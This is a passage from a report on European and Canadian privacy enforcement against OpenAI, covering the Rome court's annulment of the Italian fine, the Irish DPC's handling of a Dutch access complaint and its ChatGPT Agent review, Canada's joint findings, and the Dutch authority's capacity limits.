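According to a Cross-Border Data Forum article, a representative of another country's authority said on a call shortly after the Italian fine that its decision on OpenAI was ready and would be published very soon. By March 2026, however, no European authority other than Italy's had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch period.

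### Why the Court of Rome annulled it

On 18 March 2026 the court annulled the Garante's decision in full. Its reasons became public on 28 May, and until then commentators could only guess at them. OpenAI had raised ten grounds of appeal. The judge, Damiana Colla, decided the case on the first alone, which was that the Garante was no longer competent when it imposed the fine. Colla did not examine whether OpenAI had infringed the GDPR or whether the amount of the fine was proportionate (Tribunale di Roma, 2026).

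Both sides relied on the EDPB's Opinion 8/2019, about companies that set up or move their main establishment while a case is pending. The EDPB wrote that a company that creates an establishment in the EEA during a proceeding benefits from the one-stop-shop, and that the pending case moves to the new lead authority. Competence becomes fixed only when an authority adopts a final decision. The Garante lawfully opened its sanction proceeding in January 2024, but the DPC became lead authority in February and the Garante decided in November. On Colla's reading, the Garante should have sent the whole file to the DPC in February.

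The Garante replied that it had done so where necessary. It had forwarded its files on continuing infringements to the DPC and kept only those on infringements it considered complete before 15 February 2024. It pointed to a paragraph in which the EDPB wrote that the 2019 opinion concerned "mainly" continuing infringements. Colla drew the opposite conclusion, since "mainly" implies that the opinion covers other infringements too. If competence depended on whether an infringement was finished, a court would have to examine the merits before it knew which authority could decide them, and one case could be split between two authorities.

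Colla also rejected the Garante's argument that the rules in force at the time of the infringement should apply, reasoning that OpenAI's new establishment was a change in the facts and not in the law. As further support, Colla cited other authorities that had opened inquiries into the same matters and then sent their files to Ireland. The judgment does not name them, so it does not show whether the AP was one of them.

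Lawyers disagree about what will happen to the allegations. The law firm ADVANT Nctm, in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), expects the DPC to take them up, so that the case "merely changes hands". Christakis and Monga (2026), in *Establish, Then Escape?*, doubt that it can. They argue that the DPC's competence derives from OpenAI's Irish establishment, which did not yet exist at the time of the conduct at launch. If they are right, the ruling removes the Italian authority from the case without another authority to replace it.

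The data leak is their best example. OpenAI had 72 hours to report it, and PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) notes that this period ended before OpenAI had incorporated its Irish company. It is hard to explain why an Irish regulator should be the one to punish a failure to notify the Italian authority. But the EDPB chose the date of the final decision as its test partly to avoid cases in which no authority considers itself the lead, so a reading of its opinion that produces such a case seems doubtful. Colla did not rule on what the DPC may do. Christakis and Monga think the question may have to go to the EU's Court of Justice.

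The judgment does not bind the AP or the Dutch courts. But if they followed the same reasoning, a Dutch decision against OpenAI issued after 15 February 2024 would fail in the same way, even if it concerned only what the company did in 2023.

In June 2026 the Garante could still appeal to the Corte di Cassazione, Italy's supreme court, according to PPC Land. No appeal appears to have become public since. The web page that used to carry the decision, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), now contains only a notice that the authority has "temporarily" removed the text because of the judgment.

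### From ChatGPT to AI enforcement

In February 2025 the EDPB extended the taskforce's scope from ChatGPT to AI enforcement in general. It also decided to set up a quick response team so authorities could coordinate on urgent and sensitive matters.

By then, regulators faced the same situation with the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek as they had with OpenAI in 2023. Its developer has no establishment in the EU, so there is no lead authority, and Italy again restricted the service before anyone else. About a dozen European authorities are investigating it in parallel, according to Christakis and Monga. They point out that if DeepSeek opened a recognised European office a month before one of these authorities issued a fine, then under the Court of Rome's reasoning, that fine and all the other pending cases would fail.

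The taskforce can help a dozen authorities ask the same questions, but it cannot prevent this, because its wider remit gave it no power to decide cases. The EDPB does not appear to have published a second report on the taskforce's work.

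## What came of the Dutch inquiry and of a Dutch complaint?

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) does not appear to have published any outcome of its inquiry into OpenAI. There is no known decision, fine or closing statement, and no known announcement that the AP handed the inquiry to the Irish DPC. In the last known official mention, on 11 October 2023, the AP wrote to the government that the inquiry was ongoing.

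The AP's later publications contain few clues about the outcome. Its annual report for 2023 was mainly about algorithms and discrimination, according to Security Management's *Algoritmes en discriminatie hebben hoofdrol in privacytoezicht*. In the foreword to *Jaarverslag 2024*, the AP names Meta, Netflix, Booking.com, Clearview, Uber and LinkedIn as companies where it intervened successfully. It does not name OpenAI there, or in the chapters on AI and Big Tech. The closest reference is an unnamed employee's remark that European regulators could use the EDPB's December 2024 opinion on AI models in their ongoing AI cases.

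The DPC became OpenAI's lead authority in February 2024, so the AP may have sent it the inquiry without announcing the transfer. The AP did transfer at least one file about OpenAI that spring, a complaint about access to personal data.

### A request for training data

On 17 June 2023, ten days after the AP announced its inquiry, someone sent OpenAI an access request. The Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025), which leaves out the person's name, lists what they wanted:

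- the categories of personal data that OpenAI had processed about them;
- a copy of all their personal data used to train any model, and the legal basis for using them;
- the names of the third parties with which OpenAI had shared their data;
- the names of the third parties from which it had obtained their data;
- whether OpenAI thought any of its processing fell under Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts fully automated decisions about people.

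The reply did not satisfy them, and on 4 October 2023 they complained to the AP. The AP transferred the complaint to the DPC on 2 April 2024, about seven weeks after OpenAI's move to Ireland. The DPC first wrote to OpenAI on 25 September 2024, almost a year after the complaint, and OpenAI answered three weeks later, on 16 October.

Irish law requires the DPC to consider first whether the two sides are likely to settle within a reasonable time. The DPC thought they were, because this was a dispute between a consumer and a service provider about a failed attempt to use privacy rights. In its experience, such disputes have an obvious solution if the company cooperates. That is true of a request for account data, which a company can send, but less obviously true of training data, because the company may be unable to find what the person is asking for.

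In its October answer, OpenAI gave the complainant a copy of the personal data it held, along with the categories of data and information about who had received it. It also explained how long it keeps data and said that it trains its models on publicly available information from the internet. The DPC mentions no answer about the legal basis for training or about Article 22.

The complainant replied the next day that they were still dissatisfied, because OpenAI did not make their data easily accessible. They also objected to the use of their data for training, including data about them that search engines can find. OpenAI responded on 4 November with a more detailed explanation:

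- Its training data are unstructured and do not link information to particular identities. There is no index, like that of a search engine, for finding the data about one person.
- It can search for a specific verified identifier, such as an email address, but this will not find every piece of information about someone.
- It had searched for the complainant's verified email address and found no instances.
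- It would filter their verified personal data out of future training runs and would not train on content from their account.

The dispute then appeared resolved to the DPC, which asked the complainant to say within a set period if they disagreed. It received no reply. On 1 April 2025 it told the AP that it regarded the complaint as settled, and on 9 May it recorded that the parties had resolved the complaint "in its entirety". Under the Irish Data Protection Act, the complaint counts as withdrawn.

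The complainant never said they accepted the outcome. They had objected to OpenAI's first answer within a day, so their later silence might mean the second answer satisfied them. Or they might have given up, because by then at least 16 months had passed since their request.

### Access and erasure after the settlement

The case shows how OpenAI responds when someone in the Netherlands asks for their personal data in its training data, but it clarifies little about what the law requires. The DPC did not rule on whether searching for an email address is enough. A news article or forum post about someone will usually contain their name but not their email address, so finding no instances of the address is weak evidence that the training data contained nothing about the complainant.

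OpenAI may have a legal defence in Article 11 of the GDPR. Under this article, a company does not have to collect extra information just to identify people in its data, and the right of access does not apply if the company can show that it cannot identify the person. The right applies again if the person supplies information that makes identification possible. The DPC does not mention Article 11, so it is still undecided how much information a person must supply and how hard OpenAI must then search.

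The case is even less informative about erasure. The complainant asked for access and later objected to training, but the DPC does not record a request to delete anything. OpenAI's promise to filter the complainant's data applies only to future training, not to models it had already trained, and it depends on OpenAI being able to recognise the data as the complainant's.

The DPC accepted the complaint although the request was made eight months before OpenAI Ireland became responsible for European users. This somewhat supports the view that the DPC can deal with OpenAI's conduct from before that change. But a company can still correct an inadequate answer to an access request, whereas it cannot undo a missed deadline for reporting a data leak. The case therefore does not settle the dispute over who may punish the infringements in the annulled Italian decision.

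### How the DPC supervises OpenAI

Settlements are a normal part of the Data Protection Commission's work. Its *Annual Report 2025* records 163 notifications of amicable resolutions through the European cooperation procedure that year, up from 115 in 2024.

The same report describes one review of an OpenAI product. In February 2025 OpenAI told the DPC that it planned to launch ChatGPT Agent in the EU. This optional feature carries out multi-step tasks for a user, such as comparing flight prices or booking a table, and asks for confirmation before significant actions. The DPC read OpenAI's data protection impact assessment, its analysis of the feature's privacy risks. The DPC also asked for a demonstration of the back end, to see the safeguards OpenAI had described.

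The DPC found that OpenAI needed to tell users more about the new technology. OpenAI revised its help page, linked to it from the introductory screens, and added a warning that users should monitor the agent because they were giving it significant authority. It launched the feature in the EU in July 2025.

This was a real check before launch, and no European regulator had done the same for ChatGPT itself in 2022. However, the improvements the DPC describes all concern information for users. It does not report examining how OpenAI obtained its training data, which was the main question from 2023. The review was also not an approval. The DPC wrote about Meta's AI training that, "as with all its engagements", it had not approved the processing or found it compliant.

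The DPC announced three new formal inquiries in 2025, and none concerned OpenAI. One was about X, the social media company, using European users' data to train AI models, which shows that the DPC is willing to investigate AI training formally. It instead negotiated with Meta and LinkedIn to change their training plans, for example by improving objection forms and filters, and required both companies to report on how well the safeguards work. The DPC does not mention a similar report from OpenAI.

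### A completed inquiry in Canada

Four Canadian regulators, the federal privacy commissioner and the authorities of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta, did finish an investigation of ChatGPT. They published their findings on 6 May 2026 in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026). They examined GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT when the investigation began. They questioned OpenAI in writing, interviewed employees and tested the models themselves.

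Their subjects include all the main points of the AP's June 2023 announcement.

| Subject | Finding on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | OpenAI's changes and promises |
|---|---|---|
| Scraping | OpenAI collected too much personal data, including sensitive data and data about children, without valid consent | A filter that masks names, phone numbers and other personal data before training |
| Prompts | Training on chats served a legitimate need, but OpenAI should have obtained express consent | The same filter for chats; a notice about training for people who use ChatGPT without logging in |
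| Accuracy | OpenAI had not assessed the general accuracy of what the models said about people, and warned users too weakly | Web search with sources; published accuracy tests |
| Access, correction and deletion | OpenAI did too little, especially where it could not verify that data belonged to the person asking | More readable data exports; a way to block single details about public figures |

Three of the regulators made the findings on accuracy and on express consent for chats. Quebec's regulator made no finding on accuracy. On chats, it objected that users of the free web version received too little information and that training was on by default.

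OpenAI generally disagreed with the findings, but it had retired both models by April 2025 and agreed to send the regulators quarterly reports until it has met its commitments. The regulators disagreed on whether this was enough. The federal commissioner considered the case conditionally resolved. The British Columbia and Alberta regulators held that OpenAI had not obtained, and could not obtain, consent for the scraped data, so the new measures did not meet their laws' basic requirement. Quebec's regulator left the issues of consent and data retention unresolved.

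The finding on consent would not apply in the Netherlands, because the GDPR also allows processing based on legitimate interest. The finding that OpenAI collected too much is more relevant, since a company relying on legitimate interest must show that it needs the data. The Canadian regulators also found that people could not reasonably have expected OpenAI to train on what others had posted about them, which is also a factor in the European balancing test. The federal commissioner added that public awareness has grown since then, so the same test could give a different result for newer models.

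OpenAI told the Canadian regulators, as it did in the Dutch case, that it can give people access to training data only if it can verify that the data belong to the person asking. Otherwise it says only whether the person's name appears. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its partners acknowledged the technical difficulty, but found that a company collecting so much data with so few limits was not doing enough. The DPC, by contrast, had closed the Dutch complaint without assessing whether OpenAI was doing enough.

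OpenAI also told them that it cannot currently make a trained model forget a particular person. It handles deletion requests by blocking the person's verified data from ChatGPT's answers and filtering them out of later training runs. The AP had asked in 2023 whether OpenAI can delete such data, and the answer, at least for data inside a model, is that it can only suppress them.

### Warnings and a vision from the AP

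The AP continued to work on generative AI in general. In August 2024 it had warned about staff entering patients' or customers' data into chatbots, and this problem has grown since. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Verantwoord vooruit* (2026), its vision on generative AI, reports a rising number of leaks related to such applications. Its yearly report on leaks, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Datalekkenrapportage 2025* (2026), has a title about AI increasing the risks of phishing and data leaks.

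These warnings are meant for organisations that use chatbots, which can forbid staff to paste in a patient file but cannot change what OpenAI scraped years ago. The AP published guidance on scraping in 2024, warning that it is often not allowed. It also proposed many changes to the EDPB's opinion on AI models, and was satisfied that the EDPB would not readily assume that a model is anonymous.

The AP's vision of February 2026 followed a public consultation that began in May 2025. In the vision, the AP writes that developers can build and use generative AI lawfully under the GDPR, although it sees challenges and stresses technical safeguards. Its tone has clearly changed since October 2023, when it told the government that a legal basis for scraped personal data was unlikely. The two statements are compatible, since a developer could train on carefully selected data, but the AP now starts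 by assuming that lawful development is possible, as the EDPB had done in its opinion.

The AP holds that the GDPR applies to training data from the moment a developer collects them, because they often include personal data, and that it continues to apply at every later step unless the model is demonstrably anonymous. The AP describes removing unwanted material, such as personal data, as a separate step between collection and training.

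The vision also contains four scenarios for 2030. In the AP's preferred scenario, people can use generative AI in line with the GDPR because developers can remove personal data from their models. OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that this is not currently feasible.

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens put off the harder legal questions, promising a separate legal analysis in 2026 of the development and use of generative AI models. It wrote that regulators still had to work out further positions on lawfulness at European level.

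### Why there was no Dutch ruling

OpenAI's move to Ireland is the most convincing explanation for the period after February 2024. The AP then lost the lead to the DPC, which has issued no known draft decision that the AP could have objected to. Article 66 of the GDPR lets other authorities take urgent measures on their own territory for up to three months, but only in exceptional circumstances, which would have been difficult to argue for a service that had been available for more than a year.

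The AP had only about eight months between announcing its inquiry and the move, which is short for a case of this size. The AP began investigating Netflix in 2019 and fined it €4.75 million in 2024, and the Italian authority took 19 months to reach its decision on OpenAI. The AP's case against Clearview AI also fits this explanation. Clearview has no establishment in the EU, so the AP kept its competence and could fine the company in 2024. That case was easier on the merits, however, because Clearview turned the face photographs it scraped into biometric codes to identify people.

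The AP also chose to coordinate with other regulators. In May 2023 the minister for legal protection, Weerwind, told parliament that the AP considered effective joint action very important because generative AI crosses borders (Van Raan and Weerwind, 2023, *Het aan banden leggen van ChatGPT in Italië vanwege privacyzorgen*). By October, according to the AP's letter to the government, the taskforce had met several times and its members had agreed to align their actions as far as possible. Coordination may be why the AP did not issue its own order in 2023, but it cannot fully explain the lack of a ruling, because the Italian authority belonged to the same taskforce and still fined OpenAI.

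In parliamentary questions in May 2023, Van Raan asked about the AP's capacity and knowledge. Weerwind vouched for its expertise and mentioned extra funding, but did not say that it had enough capacity. In *Jaarverslag 2024* the AP wrote that it had too little capacity to supervise algorithms and AI, and almost no room for investigations on its own initiative. It considered such investigations increasingly urgent because people often do not notice privacy violations involving AI and so do not complain about them.

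A regulator that wants a larger budget has a reason to stress its shortages, but a parliamentary committee of inquiry had also found the AP's budget inadequate. The AP did complete other large cases in 2024, including a €290 million fine for Uber, so it could rule on a technology company despite a lack of staff. The shortage more plausibly affected which cases the AP pursued, and the letter to OpenAI appears to have been the kind of own-initiative work for which it had the least capacity.

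The AP received more than 13,500 complaints and tips in 2025, 75% more than the year before, according to DutchNews' *Privacy complaints to Dutch watchdog jump 75% in a year* (2026). Most were about organisations that were not open about the data they held or refused to delete it. AI is one of the AP's three priorities for 2026 to 2028, alongside mass surveillance and digital resilience, according to ICTRecht's *What the Dutch Data Protection Authority will focus on in 2026*. The AP again wrote, in an introduction to its work covering the same period, that its mandatory tasks leave too little capacity for investigations on its own initiative.
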